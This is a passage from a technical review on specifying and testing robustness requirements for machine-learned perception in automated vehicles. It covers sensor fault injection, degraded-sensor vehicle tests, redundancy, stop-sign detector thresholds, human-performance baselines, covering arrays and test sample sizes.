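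Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge that the camera list omits reflections that create ghost objects. Possenti and colleagues list faults for all three sensor types, including radar ghosts, and sort them by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations. The software category is a useful addition because the P-diagrams concentrate on physical causes. They also found much less research on radar hardware faults than on camera or lidar faults, so a short radar list may reflect a lack of study.

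### Adding faults to data

Fault injection means adding a fault on purpose and measuring what happens. The simplest way is to alter recorded data, which lets engineers compare the same scene with and without the fault. Ceccarelli and Secci wrote software that reproduces their camera failures, applied 130 failure configurations to a standard set of driving images, and measured the average precision of six object detectors on the altered images. They also injected failures into the front camera of a simulated self-driving car. The simulation can show how a wrong steering decision changes the camera's next images, which tests on separate images can't.

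Engineers can also inject several faults at once. In the lidar study, Chan, Dhadyalla and Donzella took a recorded scan from a 32-beam lidar and removed the points from five neighbouring lasers, as if mud had blocked them. They then applied a model of rain at 7 millimetres per hour to the remaining points. If *P* is the original strength of the returns, the altered strength is

*P′* = f_rain(f_block(*P*)).

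The researchers used a standard grouping algorithm to look for vehicles in the points. With either fault alone, the algorithm still found groups of points where the vehicles were, though the groups were often distorted. With both faults, it found no group for the vehicle in front and found groups for only two of the three vehicles on the left. The researchers had chosen settings that would strongly affect this scan, so the experiment shows that two faults together can hide a nearby car, but not how often they would.

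Li and colleagues tested neural-network object detection on camera images with part of the view obstructed, with windscreen distortion, and with both. The loss in detection performance from both together did not equal the sum of the separate losses. That alone doesn't prove that the faults make each other worse. If each fault independently hides half of the objects, together they hide 75%, because an object hidden by both counts only once. Engineers should compare the combined loss with the loss expected from independent faults rather than with the sum.

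Injecting a fault into a live sensor takes more work but requires fewer assumptions about how the fault alters the data. For *Rad-R*, the researchers bolted a motor to the radar's bracket to shake it at 20 or 40 hertz, turned the radar 5 or 10 degrees, and covered 6 or 10 of its 16 receiving antennas with copper tape. They checked each fault with a separate instrument. TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026) reviews existing sensor tests and describes new laboratory methods for testing noise factors.

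Engineers still have to decide which severities to test. Possenti and colleagues provide 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each with four severity levels. The routines imitate symptoms, so an engineer must work out which level matches a year of wear or a given repair. Ceccarelli and Secci found no reference data for rating the risk of each camera failure. Their experiments measure how much harm a failure does, but a manufacturer would need repair and warranty records to know how common it is. A sensible range of severities runs from a healthy sensor to the worst condition in which the car would still use it.

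A fault's duration matters as much as its severity. Faults can be permanent, come and go, or happen once. Possenti and colleagues inject temporary faults in bursts of consecutive frames and label every affected frame. At 30 miles per hour and 30 frames a second, the stop-sign detector gets about 179 frames between 80 metres and the sign. SR1 allows it to miss 5% of them, so a burst that hides the sign for nine frames, or 0.3 seconds, violates the requirement. The timing of a burst also affects the danger. A burst of 65 frames that begins at 80 metres hides the sign until the car can no longer stop on a wet road, whereas 65 bad frames scattered over the whole approach would leave many good frames while the car could still stop. Testers should therefore start bursts at several distances.

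### The US tests of degraded sensors

Stowe and colleagues wanted to know how sensors age on cars that stay on the road for years. They chose types of damage from published research and interviews with industry, then compared many samples in tests with stationary targets. They kept the five most informative materials for each kind of sensor. For cameras and lidar, these were the sandblasted, sealed and shellacked sheets, along with tinted sheets and sheets coated by vapour from other materials. For radar, they were asphalt, two kinds of epoxy, spruce needles, and car-body filler with aluminium mesh.

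The researchers then mounted the sensors on one car and measured how well they detected another. With the most heavily sandblasted sheet, a 128-beam lidar returned 62 points from the target car at about 13 metres, down from 2,050. Shellac stopped one camera from detecting the car at all in nine trials, but most other samples did not change the camera's maximum range. For one radar, the thickest layer of filler and mesh produced more detections than the thinner ones, possibly because it removed weak, confusing echoes. As with lidar in light rain, testing only the highest level could have missed the worst result.

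In the final tests, three production cars with both a camera and a radar each approached a soft dummy car at 25 miles per hour, with material over the radar and a clear camera. Vehicles 2 and 3 gave a warning and braked automatically in every condition. Vehicle 1 did neither in six of the 14 degraded conditions.

| Material over the radar | Levels at which Vehicle 1 failed to brake |
|---|---|
| Epoxy | none |
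| Asphalt | medium and high |
| Steel-reinforced epoxy | low and medium (high not tested) |
| Body filler with mesh | high |
| Spruce needles | high |

The sensor measurements alone would not have predicted these results. The materials changed the strength of radar echoes more than they changed the measured positions. Stowe and colleagues suggest that Vehicle 1's software may depend more heavily on echo strength. Engineers therefore need to test the whole system as well as the sensor. The braking tests used only one low speed and a stationary target, so the cars that passed might still fail when they have less time to react.

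The lane tests show why each test needs a run with a clean sensor. Vehicle 1 failed to detect the dashed left-hand line about 60% of the time even with nothing over its camera. A tester with only the shellac results would have blamed the shellac for errors that also occurred without it.

### Does a second sensor remove the need for a requirement?

A car with both a camera and a radar still needs requirements for faults in each, because one working sensor doesn't guarantee that the car will brake. Vehicle 1 had a clear camera every time it failed to brake. The effect of a second sensor depends on how the car combines the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that the camera misses 5% of cars ahead, the radar misses 10%, and the misses are independent. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle would miss only 0.5%. If the manufacturer requires both sensors to agree, to avoid unnecessary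 braking, the car would miss 14.5%, which is worse than with either sensor alone.

Sensors of different types also rarely do the same job. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) describe this as incomplete redundancy in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, because each sensor preserves only some of the information the car needs. When the camera fails, for example, the radar can't take over reading stop signs. Coverage matters too, because a forward-facing backup can't detect a cyclist beside the car.

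The independence assumption fails when one cause affects both sensors. Slush from a lorry can cover the camera and the radar together, a collision can knock both out of alignment, and a fault in a shared power supply can disable both. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of cars normally and 50% when covered in slush, and slush covers both for 2% of driving. Over all driving, each sensor misses about 2% of cars. Multiplying those averages gives a rate of about 0.04% for both missing the same car. The true rate is 0.51%, 13 times as high, and almost all of those misses happen in slush.

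Ferreira and Fallahi tell engineers to model shared causes of failure separately. The test conditions should include each sensor degraded while the other works, and both degraded by the same cause. If the tests with one sensor degraded show that the other keeps the function running, the manufacturer can justify a looser requirement on each sensor. It still can't drop the requirement for shared causes, because neither sensor can make up for the other when both are degraded.

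A backup can also hide a fault until the backup itself fails. Vehicle 1 reported a problem with its covered radar only after about three more runs, which took around 15 minutes. Vehicle 2 never gave a warning. Its radar may still have worked well enough, or the car may have been relying on its camera alone. Repeating the tests with the camera's input disabled would show which. If the car was relying on its camera alone, it also needs a limit on how long a radar fault can go unreported.

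## How does a dimension become a requirement that can be tested?

Engineers turn a list of dimensions into a testable requirement by tying it to a task and a pass mark. Conventional wording is too loose to test, as Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues show with a component that finds lane markings for a car. A typical requirement would be that, when lane markings are visible, the component must send their detected positions to the part of the car that tracks the lane. A component could meet this requirement with positions that were wrong by a metre, and the wording doesn't settle whether faint markings in heavy rain count as "visible".

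A testable requirement has seven parts:

- the task
- the measure of performance, including what counts as a correct output
- the threshold
- the dimensions, each with a range in physical units
- the rule for combining results from different cells
- the statistical confidence that the test must provide
- the system's response when conditions leave the range

The template that Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues propose covers most of these, but it has no slot for the response outside the range. It also has a slot for the number of inputs over which testers judge performance, because a hundred bad frames in a row may be harmful even if one is not.

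MLR2, the published robustness requirement for the stop-sign detector, takes its measure and threshold from MLR1 and adds six dimensions. Most of the dimensions' levels have no units, and the requirement is missing its last three parts. The measure also needs to be re-examined.

### Does MLR1 guarantee SR1?

MLR1 requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and SR1 requires correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres. A detector can meet MLR1 but violate SR1. Suppose it finds 90 of every 100 signs without a false alarm and can't find the other ten at any confidence cut-off. Its average precision is 0.90, but 90% detection is below the 95% that SR1 requires. Average precision can't exceed the highest recall, so a score of 0.95 would at least show that some cut-off finds 95% of the signs. However, the car runs at one fixed cut-off, and one that finds enough signs might produce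 too many false alarms to meet SR2.

The link to SR3, which allows a position error of 1.2 metres, is also weak. Paterson and colleagues would have developers show that a box that overlaps too little with the true one violates SR3. Developers need to show the converse, that every box that puts the sign more than 1.2 metres out fails the overlap limit. This is easy to show for sideways errors. If a sign is 75 centimetres wide, a box of the right size placed 25 centimetres to one side has an intersection over union of 0.5, and one placed 75 centimetres or more to the side doesn't overlap at all.

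Errors in distance are harder to exclude if the car estimates distance from the size of the box. A box centred on the sign but with 71% of the sign's width and height also has an intersection over union of 0.5. From that box, the car would estimate that a sign 80 metres away is 113 metres away. Keeping the error below 1.2 metres would require a minimum intersection over union of about 0.97, which is unrealistic for a distant sign only a few pixels wide. SR3 therefore needs its own test, or the car needs another source of distance, such as a map or lidar.

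It would be simpler to measure SR1 directly, as the share of frames in which the detector finds the sign at the cut-off the car uses. Developers can do this, since Paterson and colleagues later suggest comparing candidate models by their performance on SR1 and SR2.

SR1 is also ambiguous about which frames the share is calculated over. If a car passes 20 stop signs and the detector finds 19 of them in every frame but never finds the other, it can find signs in 95% of frames and still let the car drive through a junction without stopping. The share should therefore be calculated for each approach to a sign. The same problem affects validation, for which Paterson and colleagues suggest either a review by experts or a simulation in which the component just meets its requirements. If the simulated detector misses one frame in 20 at random, the car will almost always stop, but if the same number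 of misses all fall on one sign in 20, it will run 5% of stop signs.

### Ranges in physical units

The next step is to replace words such as "high" with quantities that two test teams can measure. The figures below are illustrative, but the rain bands and light levels come from BSI's taxonomy.

| Dimension | Levels in MLR2 | Levels with units |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 0; up to 2.5; 2.5 to 7.6; 7.6 to 10 mm/h |
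| Fog | none, low, medium, high | visibility above 1,000 m; 500 to 1,000 m; 300 to 500 m; 200 to 300 m (2% contrast threshold) |
| Glare | none, 0, 30, 60 | no direct sun; sun at 0°, 30° or 60° to the camera's line of sight, with at least 20,000 lux on the lens |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 1 to 2,000 lux; above 2,000 lux; below 1 lux with dipped headlights |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% | 0, 10% or 50% of the sign's face, over the lettering and over the edge |
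| Damage | none, minor, severe | 0, 5% or 20% of the face without its red colour or reflective film |
| Camera alignment | not listed | 0°, 0.25° or 0.5° from the calibrated direction |

The alignment row adds a known sensor fault that MLR2 does not include. The row's upper limit is below 0.86 degrees, the misalignment that would by itself violate SR3 at 80 metres.

Even a band with units leaves the tester some choice of conditions. At 80 metres, 21% of a sign's contrast remains when visibility is 200 metres, and 35% when it is 300 metres. Collecting all the images for that band near 300 metres would make the test easier, so the requirement should specify either how to spread the images across the band or that they all come from its hardest end.

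Some cells can't occur, such as direct sun with less than 1 lux of ambient light. Paterson and colleagues ask for data on each "viable" combination of features. Engineers should list the cells they exclude and give reasons, because otherwise a developer could drop a difficult cell by calling it unviable.

### Combining the cells

MLR2 requires the threshold to hold "over" the table, which could mean on average or in each cell. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 95% of clear frames and 60% of foggy ones, and that 90% of the frames are clear. Its average is

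0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.915.

It passes a threshold of 0.90 even though it misses 40% of the foggy frames.

Let *m*ᶜ be the performance in cell *c*, *w*ᶜ the share of the data in that cell, and τ the threshold. The requirement could then take any of these forms:

| Rule | Formula | Detector above, with τ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Σ *w*ᶜ*m*ᶜ ≥ τ | passes (0.915) |
| Every cell | *m*ᶜ ≥ τᶜ for every *c* | fails in fog |
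| Worst cell | min *m*ᶜ ≥ τ | fails (0.60) |

The every-cell and worst-cell rules are equivalent if all cells have the same threshold. The every-cell rule allows a separate threshold τᶜ for each cell, which is useful when the car drives more slowly in some conditions. The worst-cell rule produces a single number, which makes detectors easier to compare.

An average can help estimate how many signs the car will miss in a year if the weights reflect real driving rather than the images that happened to be available. It is a poor pass mark for safety because it can hide failures like the one in fog. Mean average precision for the whole dataset also usually differs from the weighted average of the scores for each cell, because it is calculated by ranking the boxes from all the images together by confidence.

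With these choices, MLR2 could read:

> In every listed cell that can occur in use, on at least 99% of approaches, the detector shall find the stop sign in at least 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it, using the car's confidence cut-off. Tests shall show this with 95% confidence for each cell. If conditions fall outside any listed range, the car shall slow down or stop safely.

The 95% confidence means that a detector below the standard in a cell should have at most a 5% chance of passing the test there. It is unrelated to the confidence score that the detector gives each box. SR2 needs a matching requirement on false alarms, tested on frames without a stop sign, including some with lookalikes such as advertisements. The 99% is a placeholder until someone can justify it based on the hazard.

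### Working down from the hazard

To derive a threshold from a hazard, engineers start with how often the harmful event can be allowed to happen and work down to the component. Suppose one missed stop sign in 10,000 miles would be acceptable, and the car passes a sign every two miles. It passes 5,000 signs in that distance, so the chance of missing each sign can be at most 0.0002. Engineers then have to convert this into an error rate for single frames.

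*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) carries out this conversion for an aircraft that must warn its pilot about "no entry" signs while taxiing. The tolerance is also 0.0002, here for each taxi operation. The aircraft travels at up to 30 knots, and the detector must work from up to 85 metres away. At top speed, the pilot's 3-second reaction time and braking at 6 metres per second squared take up about 66 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection.

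The system bases its decision on 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the detector fails on seven or more. If each image fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of missing the sign is

P(miss) = Σ C(12, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images from 12. This reaches 0.0002 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai adds a margin and requires *p* to be at most 0.1, which makes the chance of missing a sign about 0.00005.

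The threshold depends on the decision rule as well as the hazard. The detector could miss about 17% of images if five detections were enough to confirm a sign, but only about 8% if the system needed seven. Requiring fewer detections also makes it easier for false detections to trigger a warning. Pai leaves false alarms out of the calculation and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

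A larger problem is that consecutive images are not independent, because they show the same sign in the same weather. If 10% of approaches are foggy, the detector with 95% detection in clear conditions and 60% in fog misses the sign in 8.5% of images on average, which satisfies Pai's limit of 10%. But it misses the sign in at least seven of the 12 images on about 16% of foggy approaches, so the system misses about 1.6% of signs overall, roughly 80 times the tolerance.

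Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and requires developers to verify the component with realistic sequences. He still argues that the derived requirements meet the safety objective "by construction". For the limit on single images, this is true only if failures are independent and occur at the same rate on every approach. Applying the limit in every cell would catch the failures in fog. Testing whole approaches would also catch a detector that repeatedly misses one particular sign within a cell.

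### Following the numbers from car to model

Traceability means recording which higher-level requirement each lower-level one supports, and why it is sufficient. Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues provide the most detailed published chain of requirements, for a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 metres per second in a lane 3.7 metres wide.

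| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Car | stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | error in estimated sideways position above 0.66 m for no more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Learned model | accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and mean squared position error below 0.66 m |

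The step from perception to the model is the least convincing. To allow for errors that persist from frame to frame, the researchers assumed that the failure probability grows by 5% per frame, and calculated that the model would need an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then chose 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. They justified this by citing other safeguards in the car and offline test results, but gave no figures for either. Yet they used the stricter error limit to derive the thresholds for recall and precision.

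They also limited the share of frames without a detected lane marking to 79.8%, apparently because 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, their target probability for 94 such frames in a row. That calculation assumes the frames are independent, an assumption the 5% growth was meant to avoid.

The position requirement limits the mean squared error to 0.66 square metres, which allows a typical error of about 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres allowed at the level above. Because the limit applies to an average, it would also permit some much larger errors. These problems don't show that the approach is wrong, and they are easy to find because the paper sets out the chain of requirements. If a manufacturer published only the final thresholds, outsiders couldn't check them.

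Some failures can't be managed with a probability. If a particular road marking always causes the model to fail, the failure probability for that input is 1. Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues conclude that developers must eliminate such repeatable failures, even if average performance is well above the threshold.

### Using human performance as the threshold

Engineers can also require a component to cope with any change to an image that doesn't affect how well people recognize what it shows. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned this idea into a test for image classifiers. They applied computed transformations, such as added frost or blur, to images and measured how much each transformation degraded the picture.

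They could not simply use the settings of the transformations, because the same increase in brightness makes a dark photograph clearer and a bright one harder to read. They based their measure on Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an algorithm that compares a changed image with the original and estimates how much visual information remains. A VIF of 1 means no loss. The visual change between an original *x* and a changed image *x′* is

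Δᵥ(*x*, *x′*) = 1 − VIF(*x*, *x′*),

or 0 if the change improves the image or a second algorithm judges it invisible.

The researchers defined two requirements, each of which applies up to a limit on Δᵥ:

- **Correctness-preservation** requires the model's accuracy on the changed images to be at least as high as on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation** requires the model to keep the answers it gave before the change, right or wrong, at least as often as it does for the images that changed least.

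The limits came from an experiment with about 2,000 participants recruited online. Each saw an image for 200 milliseconds and then decided whether it contained a car. The experiment covered eight transformations, each with 1,000 pairs of original and changed images, and five people judged every image. Each limit was the amount of visual change at which a statistical test showed a drop in human performance. For frost, the limits were 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for consistency.

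Hu and colleagues then tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Failing is weak evidence of a problem, because a model had to show with 95% confidence that it had lost no accuracy, and one that truly lost none would still fail about 95% of the time. The test should allow a small margin, such as half a percentage point. The six models trained on the larger photographs lost only about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy within the human range. The seven trained on small, low-resolution images lost 0.8 to 8 points, which is stronger evidence of a weakness.

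#### Weaknesses of the relative rule

A poor model can meet a relative requirement. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier recognises one of three original photographs and a third of the brightened versions, so it meets correctness-preservation with an accuracy of 33%. It fails prediction-preservation because one of its six answers changed, but a model that always gave the same wrong answer would meet that requirement. Conversely, a model whose accuracy falls from 99% to 97% fails a relative requirement, although it is far better than one that stays at 80%. A safety requirement therefore also needs an absolute minimum, such as 95% in every cell.

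The human limits are also hard to apply to road images. For frost, the correctness limit was 0.84 on the larger photographs but 0.61 on the small ones, and Hu and colleagues state that each set of limits applies only to similar images. The measure needs a clean version of every test image, which a photograph taken in real fog doesn't have. It also covers the whole picture, so mud over a distant stop sign might barely change the score while hiding the only object that matters.

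Testing more participants could also change the limits. A small experiment may miss a modest drop in human performance, which would make people seem more robust and the requirement on the model stricter.

#### Are people the right standard?

A later study with more participants suggests that human performance is still a hard standard for classifiers to meet. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared classifiers with 7,718 people on 14 types of image damage. No model matched people across the full range from an intact image to one with no usable information, although a few did slightly better than people at particular levels of damage.

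To score each model, Shen and colleagues plotted its accuracy and people's accuracy against visual change, then measured the area between the two curves wherever people were more accurate. They divided this area by the total area under the human curve and subtracted the result from 1. A score of 1 means that the model did at least as well as people at every level of visual change. Unlike in a simple average, beating people at one level doesn't offset poor results at another.

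Matching these participants still wouldn't show that a car is safe. They saw a still picture for a fifth of a second, whereas a driver can watch a sign for several seconds and slow down if unsure. Paterson and colleagues propose a higher standard, that the stop-sign detector should be no less capable in fog than "a highly competent human driver". Testing this would require drivers to watch recorded approaches to signs, with enough time to react.

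Even good drivers may be the wrong standard, because people often fail to see pedestrians in dark clothes at night and a car with other sensors could do better. In fog too thick for people to see a sign, a rule based on human performance would set no requirement for the detector, but the car must still avoid driving through the junction. Human performance is therefore more useful for checking a threshold derived from the hazard than for replacing it. If people can easily see signs that the detector misses, the images contain enough information and the developers should be able to improve the model.

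The method can also apply to tasks with several parts. The online supplement *Reliability Requirements* extends it to object detection, where a model has to find an object and name it. If the overall score is the product of the parts' scores, and none of those scores drops after the change, the overall score can't drop either. The proof uses the smallest human limit among the parts, so it covers only changes that people tolerate for every part.

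### Outputs that should stay the same and outputs that should move

An object detector produces several outputs, and a change in the image should not affect all of them equally. An output is invariant if it should stay the same, and equivariant if it should change in a corresponding way. If *T* is a change to the image and *f* is the detector, these conditions are

*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for an invariant output,

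*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *T′*(*f*(*x*)) for an equivariant output,

where *T′* is the matching change to the output. For example, if a stop sign moves 20 pixels to the right in the image, the box should move 20 pixels too, but its size and the label "stop sign" should stay the same. Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, argue that a robustness requirement should specify this for each output, along with the type and range of the change.

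Rain, fog and sensor noise should leave the label and the box unchanged. Obscuration should too, because Paterson and colleagues require labellers to draw a box around the entire sign even when part of it is hidden. If a branch covers half the sign and the detector boxes only the visible half, the intersection over union is 0.5. Testers who don't know the labelling rule could mistake this for poor localisation.

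When a camera is misaligned, different parts of the system should respond differently. If the camera turns slightly, the sign moves in the image, and the bounding box should move with it. The sign's position on the road hasn't changed, so the estimate of its position in metres should stay the same.

The expected output sometimes has to change with the input. Mirroring a photograph of a "turn left" sign produces a "turn right" sign, so a test that kept the original label would count the correct answer as an error. A detector's confidence score should usually fall in thick fog, because the decision component can respond to a lower score by slowing the car.

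Strict invariance can also count an improvement as a failure. Hu and colleagues ran a widely used detector on a street photograph before and after adding slight noise. With the noise, the detector mistook a sign for a traffic light, which is a real error, but it also found a car that it had missed in the original. A safety requirement should instead specify that changing the image causes no new misses or false alarms.

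Their limit for invisible noise also shows why units matter. They set it at a variance of 0.067 without stating the scale of the pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation would be about a quarter of the full range, which most people would easily notice.

### One requirement or two?

AMLAS keeps performance and robustness requirements separate. Its safety argument contains a claim that the model satisfies each set, and each claim has its own evidence. This makes it obvious if nobody has examined variation. It also lets engineers change a threshold in one place, or set it before they finish defining the ODD.

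Shahbeigi and colleagues would join the two. In their example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions under a numbered set of conditions. They call such a set a partial operational domain, and together the sets must cover the whole intended operating context. In the lane-keeping study, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues write the full specification as pairs,

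(*R*ᵢ, {*D*ⱼ, …, *D*ₖ}),

where *R*ᵢ is a performance requirement and the *D*s are the domains in which it applies.

Joining them is useful mainly because performance requirements can then differ between conditions. For example, when visibility is between 100 and 200 metres, the manufacturer could limit the car to 20 miles per hour. According to Vassilev and colleagues' formula, the car could then stop on a wet road in about 26 metres, so the detector might need to find signs from 35 metres away instead of 80. MLR1 and MLR2 can't express this because they apply one threshold everywhere.

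The disadvantage is a longer specification, which may still have gaps. Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues build the domains by changing attributes step by step. If the first domain is dry daylight, the second is rain in daylight and the third is a dry night, every attribute appears in at least one domain, but none covers rain at night. Engineers have to add such combinations deliberately. The lane-keeping study derives thresholds for only its first domain, so it doesn't show how they would change in the others.

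Pai goes further and proposes a single error budget. On this view, a failure under unusual inputs means that engineers described the ODD or the distribution of inputs inadequately. The total error rate would be the rate of errors due to poor robustness plus the rate of ordinary mistakes on new inputs. This would connect both rates directly to the hazard, but the total is an average over all inputs, so it could hide poor performance in rare fog, as happened in the 0.915 example.

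The joined form is better for the final requirement because it puts the threshold and its conditions together, so a tester can give each cell a clear pass or fail. The separate robustness claim is still useful in the safety case, where engineers have to justify the dimensions and ranges they chose.

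## How many combinations and how many samples must be tested?

When a requirement applies in every cell, each new dimension multiplies the number of cells to test. The stop-sign table has 1,728 cells from only six features, whose numbers of levels multiply together (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). Adding the three levels of camera alignment would raise the number to 5,184. Each cell also needs many samples, since one correct detection is weak evidence about how often a detector fails.

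### Removing combinations that can't occur

The sun can't shine directly into the camera when it is dark. The stop-sign table has three levels with direct sun and one dark level, so this rule removes 3 of the 12 combinations of glare and ambient light and leaves 1,296 cells.

Shahbeigi and colleagues use the same idea for camera faults. They give each of 22 noise factors two or three states, such as normal, low and high, and combine the states within each of the five noise-factor groups. The last column shows the grid sizes they report after removing contradictory combinations.

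| Group | Factors | All combinations | Reported grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece-to-piece variation | 5 | 72 | 72 |
| Change over time | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| Usage | 6 | 144 | 108 |
| Environment | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| System interaction | 4 | 24 | 24 |

Only the usage grid shrinks. Its size of 108 combinations is consistent with applying one rule, that an impact on the vehicle always knocks the camera out of place. Shahbeigi and colleagues list two more dependencies in this group, one of them between scratches and obstructions. Strictly enforcing all three would leave 70 combinations. But scratches and obstructions only "often co-occur", and a lens can be scratched without being obstructed. Engineers should remove only impossible combinations and use knowledge of which conditions often occur together to decide what to test first.

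The five grids contain 252 combinations in total. Testing them separately would miss any interaction between groups, such as ageing electronics (change over time) with low light (environment). Crossing all five gives

72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 = 80,621,568 combinations.

One listed dependency pairs a vibrating mount with a misplaced camera, which are in different groups. Even if engineers enforced it strictly, about 67 million combinations would remain. Shahbeigi and colleagues don't explain how to combine the groups, and they leave the choice of the most critical conditions to future work.

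### Covering every pair or triple of levels

A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of levels from any two features appears at least once. Stronger arrays do the same for any three features, or more. With three yes-or-no features, four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Rain | Fog | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

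Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. Testing every combination of all three conditions would take eight tests. The four combinations left out include rain, fog and darkness together, which is probably the hardest case for a camera.

The stop-sign table has 183 pairs of levels, and each test covers 15 of them. Rain and fog alone have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, and a test can include only one, so covering every pair takes at least 16 tests. Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests, because rain, fog and glare have 4 × 4 × 4 combinations.

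The minimum number of tests depends on the factors with the most states, so including more factors adds few tests. None of the 22 camera factors has more than three states, so covering every pair of states takes at least 9 tests and covering every triple at least 27, compared with 80.6 million for every full combination. The actual number is usually higher. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, suggest allowing for two or three times the minimum. They estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every four-way combination of 20 inputs with ten values each, whereas testing every full combination would take 10²⁰.

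The array must also leave out excluded combinations. If a row combines darkness with direct sun, testers can't run it, and they lose the other 14 pairs it was meant to cover.

Engineers can also check how many combinations an existing dataset contains. Combinatorial coverage is the share of valid pairs, triples or larger combinations that appear at least once. If a set of photographs contains 150 of the 183 pairs in the stop-sign table, its pairwise coverage is 82%, and engineers can photograph the 33 missing pairs next. NIST suggests that such measures may be the only way to judge whether testing of an autonomous system is adequate, because the usual measures of how much code the tests run don't apply to many AI components.

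Researchers disagree about whether coverage predicts performance. An earlier critique claimed that coverage does not correlate with a model's errors on natural inputs. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) found a correlation on images of handwritten digits. This is useful evidence against the critique, but recognizing digits is a much simpler task than finding signs on a road.

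### Do failures need only a few conditions?

Covering arrays work well if most failures need only two or three conditions to coincide. The evidence that they do comes from conventional software. Kuhn and colleagues describe a review of US recalls of software-controlled medical devices. Of the 342 reports reviewed, 109 had enough detail to analyse. Testing every pair of settings would have exposed the flaw in 97% of these, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.

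Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a NASA data system and concluded that no failure in the software they reviewed needed more than four to six conditions. NIST's *Our Research Program* now also gives an upper limit of six, based on thousands of failure reports. The reports cover only failures that somebody noticed and could explain, so failures that need seven conditions may be underrepresented. Pairwise testing also did less well on some software. On NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, it found over 80% of some kinds of bug in the planning software but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

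Unlike this software, a learned detector may fail on only some of the inputs that share a combination of conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives an example of a software fault that appears when "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2". Every input that meets both conditions triggers it, so one test is enough. But fog and darkness together might cause a detector to miss 40% of signs, and a single image from that cell would then give a correct result 60% of the time. A covering array therefore helps engineers choose cells, but they still have to decide how many samples to take from each.

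*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested covering arrays on models that answer questions about photographs. The study altered each photograph in five ways, such as blur, and each question in five ways, such as typing errors, at four strengths each. This gave 400 combinations of an altered photograph and an altered question for each of 1,500 questions. Two models from the Qwen family answered 540 and 658 of the questions correctly in all 41 tests that altered the photograph, the question, or neither, but not both. Yet they got 29% and 26% of those questions wrong under at least one combination. These failures are hard to see in the average because they made up fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions.

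Pairwise arrays of 25 tests found only 53% and 57% of the affected questions. However, Wan and Wang counted the type and the strength of each change as separate features, so their arrays had to include blur with typing errors at some strength, but not severe blur with severe typing errors. In the stop-sign table, high fog is one level of one feature, so a pairwise array always combines it with high rain. The combinations a pairwise array must include therefore depend on how engineers define the features, and pairwise testing may not miss as many failures in a stop-sign detector.

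Tests of pairs of changes may already show much of the effect of combining three or four. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) measured how five models performed under one or two changes at a time and used the results to predict performance under three or four. The five tasks included recognising traffic signs and detecting objects in driving images. According to the paper's summary, the predictions were off by less than 7% when averaged over groups of tests. This doesn't establish an upper limit of six conditions for learned models, and a small average error can hide a large one in a particular cell. Covering every pair is a sensible minimum for a learned component, but it is far from exhaustive testing.

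### How many samples does one cell need?

Suppose a detector must succeed at least 95% of the time in a cell. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. Testers want a detector at or below 95% to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so they need

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

Fifty-nine successes without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least 95%. Doing this in all 1,728 cells takes 101,952 samples. The rewritten version of MLR2 sets a stricter threshold, requiring the detector to succeed on 99% of approaches in each cell. This takes 299 approaches per cell without a failure, or about 517,000 for the whole table.

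#### Good detectors often fail

The zero-failure test uses the fewest samples, but many good detectors fail it. A detector with a true success rate of 97% passes in a given cell only 0.97⁵⁹ = 17% of the time, and one with 99% passes 55% of the time. A detector would need a failure rate no higher than about 1 in 147,000 to have a 50% chance of passing in all 1,728 cells.

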